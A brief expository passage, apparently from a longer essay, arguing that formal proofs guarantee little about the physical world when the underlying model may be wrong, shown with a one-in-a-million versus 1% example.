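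They have less force where the relevant world is small and well understood, such as the memory of a computer. For the physical world, a proof's guarantee depends heavily on the model. Suppose a proof establishes that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million if the model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the proof only guarantees that the overall chance is below about 1%. Improving the model could lower that figure much more than strengthening the proof would.
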